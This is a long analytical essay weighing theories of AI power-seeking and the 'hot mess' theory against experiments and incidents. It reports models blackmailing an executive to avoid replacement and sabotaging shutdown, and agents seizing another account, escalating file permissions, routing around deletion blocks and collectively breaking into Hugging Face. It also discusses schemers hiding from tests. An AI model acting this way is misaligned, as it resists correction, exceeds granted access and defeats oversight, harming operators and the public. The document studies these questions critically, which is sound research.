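The philosophical argument goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in 2012. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that even if power is useful for many goals, it doesn't follow that agents would pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

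The claim that power is useful is close to a truism. A model that ignores a spare server does not refute it, because the server may still have been useful. The claim that trained systems will pursue power could easily be wrong, and researchers can test it on a small scale. The claim that this pursuit will be catastrophic matters most and is the hardest to test safely.

Even the modest claim about pursuit often yields no prediction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may have limited predictive use, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. If an agent has to choose between a larger budget and wider permissions, a theorist who doesn't know its goal can't predict which it will choose, so neither choice would count against the theory. According to the paper, the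 thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, but nobody should run an experiment that gives an agent that chance.

### Three endings against one

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) is an attempt to replace intuition with proof. Alexander Turner, its lead author, later questioned MIRI's growing confidence.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it switches off permanently. If it goes right, it reaches a corridor with three rooms and can stay in any one of them. This gives four possible endings. A reward function assigns each ending a number, and an optimal agent, which here means one that maximizes its long-run average reward, chooses the ending with the highest number.

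Any four different numbers can be assigned to the endings in 24 ways. The highest number falls on "off" in 6 of these and on one of the rooms in the other 18, so going right is optimal for three-quarters of the assignments. With n rooms the share is n/(n + 1), or 99 per cent for 99 rooms.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as the reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions and adjusted so that the starting position itself doesn't count. If each ending's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for "off" and 3/4 for the best of three rooms. Going right, towards the rooms, therefore gives the agent more power, and it is also optimal for most reward functions. But the paper includes another environment in which gaining power is not optimal for most reward functions.

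The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the labels changed, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its reward values favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones that look nothing like the game's score.

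The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally, that the world has a finite number of states, and that the agent can see which state it is in. "Most" here means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. They expected their main conclusions to hold more widely, and conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But they wrote that they did not yet understand formally if, when or why such agents would disempower anyone.

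No observation can refute the theorem. If a trained robot goes left, either its reward is among the quarter that favour being off, or it isn't the kind of optimal agent the theorem describes.

### What the counting leaves out

In his best objection, Thorstad replaces the "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can wander through but never leave. Suppose the left-hand path in the example led to nine ways of counting sheep. Nine of the twelve endings would then be on the left, so three-quarters of all assignments would favour going left.

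A defender could accept this, but then developers could easily remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between nine ways of counting sheep and being off. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but making it means giving up the method of counting endings that produced the original result.

The objection seems right, at least if someone uses the theorem to forecast behaviour. The number of outcomes an option leaves open depends partly on how the modeller divides up the world. The defender could count outcomes as different only when real agents would care about the difference, but would then need evidence of what trained systems care about. The theorem doesn't provide any.

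Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. An agent that most wants to be off will switch itself off, even if many rearrangements of its values would have led it to stay on. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them, and training is unlikely to shuffle values at random. A system trained to sort email might learn to care too much about an empty inbox, but training probably won't swap the value it places on sorting email with the value it places on setting fire to the office.

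### From optimal agents to trained ones

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents are optimal, because trained agents may not be even approximately optimal. They required only that a decision procedure be "retargetable", roughly meaning that changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect it towards other outcomes. If more settings direct it towards the larger set of outcomes, it will tend to seek power under most settings. This result covers many more kinds of system, but it is still based on counting settings and doesn't predict which ones training will produce.

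In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his online account of the original result. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model made of states and actions, like the fork and its rooms.) He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of reward. During training, reward determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces what the network has just done. The trained network need not have reward as its goal, just as a child who practised the piano for praise may end up loving the piano.

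Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, argued that developers are unlikely to produce a schemer just by enlarging language models and lightly tuning them on human ratings. His claim excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. When a commenter asked about training a model for a very long time on outcomes in a wide variety of situations, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea, since "You train for agency, you might well get agency". The exclusion matters more now that companies sell agents trained to complete long tasks.

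Other commenters still thought he had gone too far. One put the chance that light tuning would produce a schemer at around 5 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. Another said that developers design reinforcement learning to maximise reward, and that it would be odd if its imperfections happened to make an unsafe system safe.

Experiments can help settle this dispute, because it is about whether trained systems resemble agents that choose means for the sake of a goal. Suppose such an agent learns that its developers will replace it. Its expected gain from resisting is

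gain = q × (V₁ − V₂) − c

where q is the chance that resistance works, V₁ is how well its goal will fare if it stays, V₂ is how well the goal will fare under its successor, and c is the expected cost of trying. If q is 0.5, V₁ is 10, V₂ is 2 and c is 1, the gain is 3, so the agent resists. If the successor would serve the goal equally well, the gain is −1, so it steps aside. Researchers can vary what they tell a model about its successor and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If it resists just as often when resistance would do nothing for its goal, the cause must be something else, such as confusion, imitation or a desire to survive for its own sake.

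### Six premises and a review of the evidence

Carlsmith tries not to rely on the idea that agents maximise anything. He thinks losing control of systems that plan and seek power would differ in kind from other accidents, because something like nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

He also considers a simpler argument, that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and so should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves. He finds it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

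Different evidence bears on each of Carlsmith's six premises. Companies now compete to sell systems that plan; if they had found no use for them, the premise about incentives would have looked weak. The premise that safe systems are much harder to build would lose support if developers could cheaply train planning agents that never sought unintended power in any situation they met. Wide deployment of strategically aware agents without a serious incident would count against the premise about damage. A critic who halves Carlsmith's 40 per cent estimate for the premise about difficulty also halves his final estimate, and doesn't need a view on what is optimal for most reward functions.

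Thorstad attacks the premises about difficulty and power-seeking. He grants that some misalignment is likely, since a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But catastrophe requires a system willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals. In a common example of misplaced goals, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put somewhere with plenty of keys. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer and smaller as systems train on a broader range of situations, which is a good prediction because it could turn out to be wrong. His other evidence is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours for research in order to cure cancer quickly, and it gave sensible moral reasons for refusing. Like a chatbot's assurances that it is friendly, that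 answer is little evidence of what a more powerful system would do.

Before the recent experiments, there was little direct evidence either way. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, a few ambiguous cases of goals that generalised wrongly, and no public example of an AI system seeking power for a misaligned goal. Hadshar judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The expectation of power-seeking rested largely on conceptual arguments and formal proofs.

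Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. One agreed that the details of what current systems could do weren't very important to their view of the world. Another guessed that they gave arguments 60 per cent of the weight and examples 40 per cent. One explanation for the lack of examples was that existing systems weren't yet goal-directed enough.

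This auxiliary assumption implied that examples of power-seeking should appear as systems became more goal-directed. Companies have since released agents that can work through long tasks, and examples have appeared, so Hadshar's finding is now out of date. This is some evidence for the theory. It would be stronger evidence if anyone had specified how goal-directed a system had to be, or how often it should misbehave, because the same assumption could also have explained a lack of examples in 2026.

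### Blackmail and shutdown

The best-known of the newer experiments is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which 16 models from several companies managed email for a fictional firm. In one scenario, the messages revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. In a control condition, the models had no particular goal and faced no threat of replacement, and none blackmailed the executive.

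The control shows that the threat and the goal made a difference, but another variation tells us more about why. When the researchers told the models that the replacement would pursue the same goal, many still chose blackmail. An agent that wants to survive only for the sake of its goal has no reason to do this. The result therefore counts against instrumental convergence as the whole explanation. Models may value their own survival, or they may be completing a story in which a threatened machine fights back. (The second possibility fits less well with another result. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test, though such statements may be a poor guide.)

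In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged 7. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined the same set-up and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions clearly said that shutdown took priority over the problems.

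Most of the resistance thus seems to have come from conflicting instructions. A defender could answer that the clearer wording changed the model's goal, so that resisting no longer served it. If so, one sentence is enough to give a capable model a goal that resistance doesn't serve. That would count against the view that such goals are rare or hard to instil, at least in systems of this kind.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used special training to reduce o3's rate of covert actions from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Covert actions included secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. If scheming were a stable strategy for protecting a goal, one might expect it to be harder to train away. However, the trained model also recognised tests more often, which explained part of the improvement, so the true reduction may be smaller.

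### The comparison with ape language

In the 1970s several psychologists taught apes to use signs and reported that the apes could form simple sentences. Herbert Terrace, who led the project with a chimpanzee named Nim, changed his mind when he studied the videotapes and saw that Nim had mostly been repeating signs his teachers had just made. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming has similar weaknesses. They think researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, rely too much on anecdotes, and often lack a theory on which to base predictions.

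*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists related criticisms, some from people who ran the experiments. A scenario can encourage the unethical behaviour it is meant to detect, as the teachers of Nim, a chimpanzee taught sign language, prompted his signs. An experiment may also show only that a model can scheme when pushed, not whether it tends to.

These criticisms apply most strongly to single transcripts. They apply less to the blackmail and shutdown studies, which compared different conditions and counted the results. In both cases, the comparison weakened the most alarming interpretation.

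The experimenters could reasonably reply that, while a chimpanzee that only copies signs doesn't have a language, a model that copies blackmail from a novel has still sent the threatening email. Anyone who wants to prevent harm should care about that whatever the cause. But instrumental convergence is a theory about the cause, and imitation would be a rival explanation.

### Incidents in ordinary use

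Shaffer Shane and colleagues wanted evidence that didn't depend on invented scenarios, so they looked for transcripts that users had posted on X (formerly Twitter). They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A language model discarded nearly 95 per cent of these, and another, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9 for how strongly each suggested scheming or something related. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of 5 or more.

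A score of 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence and that a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than a mundane one, though the behaviour might be minor or the evidence partial. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. Thirty scored 7 or more, and the highest score was a single 8. Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other, but this check covered only 52 posts.

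The 698 incidents include behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, such as open disobedience, so not all of them involved scheming. In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to a widely used software project. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. It did this openly, and its instructions, which its owner later released, didn't explicitly call for it.

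Some cases look like power-seeking on a small scale. After an operator revoked one agent's access to a chat service, the agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. In a second case, an agent gave itself permission to change files it was only supposed to read. Both agents gained access that someone had denied them, and Hadshar could find no case that went this far in 2023. But each agent took only what its current task seemed to need, and neither showed any sign of accumulating power for later.

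The study's categories can be interpreted broadly enough to fit the evidence. It uses the same incident, in which an agent found another way to delete files after being blocked, as an example of both misalignment and possible "goal guarding", an attempt to preserve one's own goals. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that coding assistants may have an implicit goal of writing code, which would explain why they persist despite restrictions. That may be right, but if persisting with any task counts as guarding the goal of doing it, the label adds nothing to the observation. The label would be informative if coding assistants also resisted attempts to retrain them for other work.

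Simple incompetence is another explanation. One user asked a coding agent to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that many of the more serious harms could have come from misread instructions, and they told Claude to assume a mundane error when in doubt.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. This could mean that models became more inclined to scheme, or that people used agents more. Companies released several new agents during those months, and if people gave agents five times as many tasks, a constant rate of misbehaviour would produce nearly the same increase. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it has no figure for the total number of tasks. It proposes a better test: tracking whether the share of incidents that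 look strategic rather than mistaken grows as models become more capable. It would count against the theory if more capable models made fewer mistakes and the strategic incidents disappeared too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

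This incident is far more serious than an unwanted blog post, and people could cite it afterwards as evidence for almost any theory of AI risk. It is harder to say what each theory would have predicted in June.

Goodhart's law is the closest match, because it would lead us to expect agents trained to get high scores to take an interest in whatever produces the score. But stealing the answers would have been a more direct way to get a high score, and a defender of the law would surely have counted that as a successful prediction too.

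Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek access, information and allies, and many of these agents did. It also predicts that agents with other goals would do much the same, but the incident can't confirm this because the agents shared a task. If METR is right about the motive, they sought access for one narrow purpose, as any competent agent with that purpose might.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange preferences that nobody intended. A fixation on scorers could be one such preference, since developers train agents on an enormous number of scored tasks. But Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that such preferences are hard to predict, so their theory gave no particular reason to expect this one.

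The theory of competitive selection is about which agents companies keep and copy over many rounds, so a single break-in during one company's test is almost no evidence for or against it.

The "hot mess" theory fits the evidence worst, because it predicts that capable systems will fail through inconsistency, but hundreds of agents worked together on one attack. Its defenders could point out that about 500 agents didn't join, or that individual agents may have behaved erratically.

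Suppose that, before July, an incident like this had a probability of 30 per cent under Goodhart's law, 30 per cent under instrumental convergence and 5 per cent under the hot mess theory. With these illustrative figures, the break-in favours each of the first two theories over the hot mess theory by 6 to 1 but does not help to decide between those two. A more ordinary explanation is also possible, since the evaluation asked the agents to hack, and agents told to attack one system may attack another without any general interest in power.

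A controlled experiment in a sealed environment could separate these explanations better. Researchers could give half the agents a full account of how the scorer works. If those agents stayed within bounds while the others tried to get out, the escape attempts were probably aimed at the score. Researchers could also leave something within easy reach that can't affect the score but would help with later tasks, such as spare computing time or a password that would keep working. They could vary the agents' goals, including some that extend beyond the test, and include some tasks that don't involve hacking. If agents with very different long-term goals took the resource, and took it more often the more useful it was to them, that would support instrumental convergence. If they understood its value, could have taken it at little risk and consistently left it alone, that would count against the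 theory for systems of that kind, provided they hadn't recognised the test.

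## Whether AI systems fail by pursuing goals or by being inconsistent

An agent can seek power to achieve a goal only if it keeps the goal long enough to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect highly capable AI systems to keep their goals that long, and to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong ones. According to the hot mess theory, capable systems will mostly fail in scattered ways that serve no goal. Researchers have tried to measure which kind of failure occurs.

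### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then an AI researcher at Google Brain, proposed in the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. The familiar story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips assumes that a very intelligent machine will be "supercoherent", meaning that it pursues a well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this because humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they sabotage themselves and want incompatible things. When language models misbehaved, they did something ill-conceived that depended on the wording of the prompt or on chance, and almost never pursued a rival goal.

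To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both made a list and ranked.) None of the 14 knew the hypothesis or ranked both qualities. In every category, the entries that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group ranked as less coherent.

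Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study. His raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the instructions combined several questions, including how well a single fixed aim explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A single aim explains a thermostat's behaviour better than Google's simply because a thermostat has less to do. Sohl-Dickstein also worried that people understand a crow's actions less well than a sea anemone's, and may mistake a plan they can't follow for the absence of a plan.

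Even a perfect survey wouldn't establish that incoherent AI is less dangerous. In the online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader took the essay to assume that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently, and called that version of the argument "obviously wrong". *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking instead how much influence a system has over its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this, writing that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 0.5 to 0.2, effective capability still rises from 5 to 20. AI could therefore become steadily more dangerous even if his hypothesis is true.

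### Bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used a measurement instead of the raters' opinions. Sohl-Dickstein was on the team, which did the research through a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Its bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and its variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. With squared error,

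error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

where the researchers add up variance and error over all the questions before dividing. A score of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means that all its error comes from inconsistency.

Two hypothetical models take a test of ten questions, each with two options. If (1, 0) represents the right answer and (0, 1) represents the wrong one, a wrong answer has a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2.

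- Model A is always right on six questions and always wrong on the other four. Its average error is 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. Its answers never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0.
- Model B is right 60 per cent of the time on each question. Its average error is also 0.8. Its average answer is (0.6, 0.4), which gives a squared bias of 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.48/0.8, or 0.6.

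Both models score 60 per cent on average, but only A errs the way a system with a settled wrong aim would.

A very accurate model can have high error-incoherence, because the measure describes the mixture of errors rather than their number. If a model like B has the same chance p of being right on every question, its error-incoherence equals p. If its accuracy improved from 60 to 90 per cent, its error-incoherence would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, even though it would make a quarter as many mistakes.

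Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about safety, such as how they felt about being disconnected. The team collected at least 30 samples for each question. On the knowledge tests, they varied both the random seed and the worked examples in the prompt. They also asked the Claude and OpenAI models to give a probability for each option, so that the answers could reflect uncertainty instead of a single guess. For the software tasks, they recorded which of the project's automatic tests each attempt passed. Their main multiple-choice results use a version of the split based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, but squared error gave broadly similar results.

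### Longer reasoning

Their most robust finding is that inconsistency accounts for a larger share of models' error the longer the models reason or act. This held for every type of task and all the frontier models they tested.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain the pattern. To check, the team split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably less consistent. By contrast, instructing models to reason for longer slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because a model with more time corrects more of its own mistakes.

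*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the four options, while a long one can justify any of them. If so, the result comes from the exam questions and would appear whoever answered them. Giving people the same questions could test this. If people's answers varied just as much on longer attempts, we would learn little about AI in particular from the result.

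### Larger models

Comparing models of different sizes is a better test of the theory, because the danger is supposed to come from systems more capable than today's, but the results are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in their study (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Error-incoherence fell on the easy questions as models got larger. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise.

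Larger models had both lower bias and lower variance. Bias fell at about the same rate whatever the difficulty, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions. Error-incoherence rises when variance falls by a smaller proportion than squared bias. For example, if squared bias falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2, total error falls from 0.8 to 0.3, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

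Variance's share of the error rose most clearly with model size in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

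In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the small networks missed the target because they couldn't do the task, not because they were aiming at something else. Another reason for caution is that the networks always chose their most likely next output, so the variation seems to come from the 4,096 different starting points and not from inconsistency between attempts at the same problem.

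Developers can also change error-incoherence without changing the model. If they average several answers to a question, the variance is divided by the number of answers and the bias stays the same. Averaging eight of Model B's answers would cut its variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and its error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.16. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with up to 32 answers from o4-mini. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't go back and try again. But it could compare several plans before carrying one out, and a company that built agents this way would reduce random errors but leave any consistent wrong aim in place.

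### From exam mistakes to goals

Bias is defined only where researchers know the right answer, and it doesn't imply a goal. For example, a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is biased, but it can make that mistake consistently without pursuing any goal.

The opposite confusion, mistaking a schemer for a hot mess, matters more. A schemer that tried its best on tests, got 95 per cent of two-option questions right and slipped at random on the rest would have an error-incoherence of 0.95, so it would look like a hot mess. RobertM makes this objection too, writing that deceptive schemers would look "incoherent" but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring them.

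The safety questions bear more directly on goals. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, its choice switched between the two options on almost every sample. This is some evidence against Sonnet 4 having a settled, openly stated wish to stay switched on. But the researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, and a model that hid its preferences would not state them. In a second version of the test, they removed the options, which left no right answer to measure bias against. They could measure only how much the answers varied, and some of that variation may have been in wording.

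An agent can also vary its methods while pursuing the same goal, like a burglar who tries a different window every night. One commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so a perfect player of rock-paper-scissors would count as highly incoherent. The software tasks partly avoid this problem, because two different repairs count as the same result if they pass the same tests. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar distinction from 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents usually picked the same tools in the same order but varied the details of how they used them, and only consistency in the choice and order of tools predicted success. Some variation between runs is evidently harmless, so a test for goals should compare what the runs achieve.

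The most serious gap is that inconsistency across runs does not imply inconsistency within a run. Suppose an agent adopted a different wrong goal in each of ten runs and pursued each competently. The ten runs would look very inconsistent, yet any one of them could be a disaster. Replying to RobertM, one of the study's researchers acknowledged that the team had not examined whether errors within a single transcript are correlated. A commenter who defended the study thought such an agent unlikely, because one that lost track of its goal between runs would probably also lose track of it from day to day and get nothing done. That is plausible for long projects, but less so for a harmful act that takes an hour.

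The same commenter explained better than the study did why its results bear on Yudkowsky's theory. In that theory, training produces general competence more reliably than it produces the right goal. A competent system with a wrong goal would do whatever served that goal best, so its failures should be consistent unless random behaviour served the goal equally well. Scattered failures are therefore evidence against the theory. The commenter thought this evidence "extremely weak", and an example with invented numbers suggests why. A system with a wrong goal would also get some chemistry questions wrong, so scattered mistakes on exams might have a probability of 80 per cent under Yudkowsky's theory and 90 per cent under the hot mess theory. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.1.

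The author who replied to RobertM agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The team then revised the paper and its accompanying blog post. They now write "error-incoherence" and warn in the blog post that their method limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. In the revised paper, they still go well beyond their measurements by concluding that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures probably won't correspond to any stable goal.

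### Newer models and longer tasks

The experiments date from the summer of 2025, and companies have released several generations of models since. Nobody seems to have measured error-incoherence in the newer models, but some studies have examined related properties.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on research and customer-service tasks, running each model five times per task. It measured a model's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the model succeeded. This is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

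This supports the hot mess theory less than it first seems to, because a small model that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent at it. Consistency and error-incoherence can also suggest opposite conclusions. If Model B improved from 60 to 90 per cent, its consistency would rise from 0.04 to 0.64, which looks like progress towards coherence, but its error-incoherence would rise too. The kind of failure may be more informative. In the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke the rules less often than older ones, and the most common violation among all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which looks more like a mistake than the pursuit of a goal.

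Longer tasks give agents more time to lose track of what they are doing. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, a quarter of which would take a person two hours or more. It identified "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making orderly progress, by a sudden jump in the variety of tools the agent used over a few steps. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19 per cent, apparently because they attempted more ambitious plans. The hot mess theory predicts this sort of result. However, the method would miss an agent that kept repeating the same useless call, since that involves no variety, and it could count a sensible change of plan as a meltdown.

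Khanal and colleagues also quote an older result that can be used to estimate the mixture of errors. GPT-4o succeeded in 61 per cent of its attempts at a set of retail customer-service tasks, but had only a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at a task eight times out of eight. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, as Model B is, that chance would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2 per cent. If it had always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the others, as Model A does, the chance would have been 61 per cent. The actual figure was between the two, so a good part of GPT-4o's failure came from consistently failing at particular tasks.

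Other researchers have tested whether models' stated preferences are coherent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models are less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and that such cycles appeared less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest. That counts against the hot mess theory, at least for stated preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes the trend. It tested whether a model's preferences ran in one direction all the way along each of 100 "ladders" of options. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 Mini passed on 74 per cent of the ladders and the larger GPT-5.4 on only 59 per cent. But reasoning helped models of every size, and raised the smallest from 25 to 58 per cent. If companies keep improving how models reason, stated preferences may become more coherent even if size alone doesn't make them so.

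### What each theory would have to give up

During his doctorate in computational neuroscience, Sohl-Dickstein saw incompatible theories of the brain survive because experiments recorded too few neurons to refute any of them. He thinks speculation about advanced AI has the same problem when people don't name experiments that could prove them wrong.

His own theory initially met this standard better than most. It predicted a direction, and he said that intelligence and coherence rising together would count against it. On easy questions they did rise together, if model size is a proxy for intelligence and error-incoherence is a fair measure of incoherence. Hägele and colleagues now make the weaker claim that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence, which only its complete disappearance would contradict. The claim about hard questions is easier to refute, provided that someone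 fixes the questions in advance. Otherwise, when the next models answer today's hard questions easily and consistently, a supporter can always point to harder ones.

Supporters could also reconcile a coherent failure with their theory. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They worry that the second part could dominate where developers specify the objective badly. So if an agent steadily pursued a wrong goal, a supporter could blame the objective. They could say this even of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since training had presumably rewarded high scores. That might well be true, but the theory would then rule out only the steady pursuit of goals that training didn't reward, and it would no longer conflict with Goodhart's law. To keep this explanation from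 being ad hoc, independent auditors could examine the training objective beforehand and write down which unintended behaviour it would reward.

People who expect AI systems to pursue wrong goals consistently can also explain away contrary evidence, by saying that systems which fail at random aren't capable enough yet. One commenter on RobertM's post wrote that their views didn't depend on how or when AI systems become coherent, because any system able to carry out long and complex plans must be coherent. Another added that AI companies are deliberately training systems to carry out such plans. Both have a point, but staying with an assigned task for a week is different from holding on to a goal that nobody assigned, and only the second is misalignment.

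An experiment could separate the theories by blocking a harmful action and checking whether the agent finds another way to achieve the same result. Suppose an agent working on a long software project sometimes deletes the record of its own actions. Researchers make the file impossible to delete and run the project a hundred more times. An agent pursuing the goal of avoiding oversight should try something else, such as editing the record or switching off the program that writes it. An inconsistent agent should mostly stop or make unrelated mistakes. The researchers would have to repeat this with increasingly capable models on the same tasks, in settings that the models don't recognise as tests. For the test to be severe, they should also confirm that it catches a model trained to avoid oversight.

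The hot mess theory would lose support if the serious failures of more capable models increasingly served the same unintended goal, and the models found new ways to pursue it when researchers blocked the old ones, even though auditors had found nothing in training that rewarded it. Evidence against the theory of steady wrong goals would be serious failures that served no consistent goal, either between runs or within them, and rarely continued once the model met an obstacle, up to a level of capability that the theory's defenders had named in advance.

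Serious failures of every kind might also become very rare. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that incoherence, unlike a hidden goal, would be "obvious at every stage of development", so a long run of capable agents that hardly ever behaved erratically would count against his theory. Someone who believes that AI systems hide their goals could still say that the systems were waiting to act on them.
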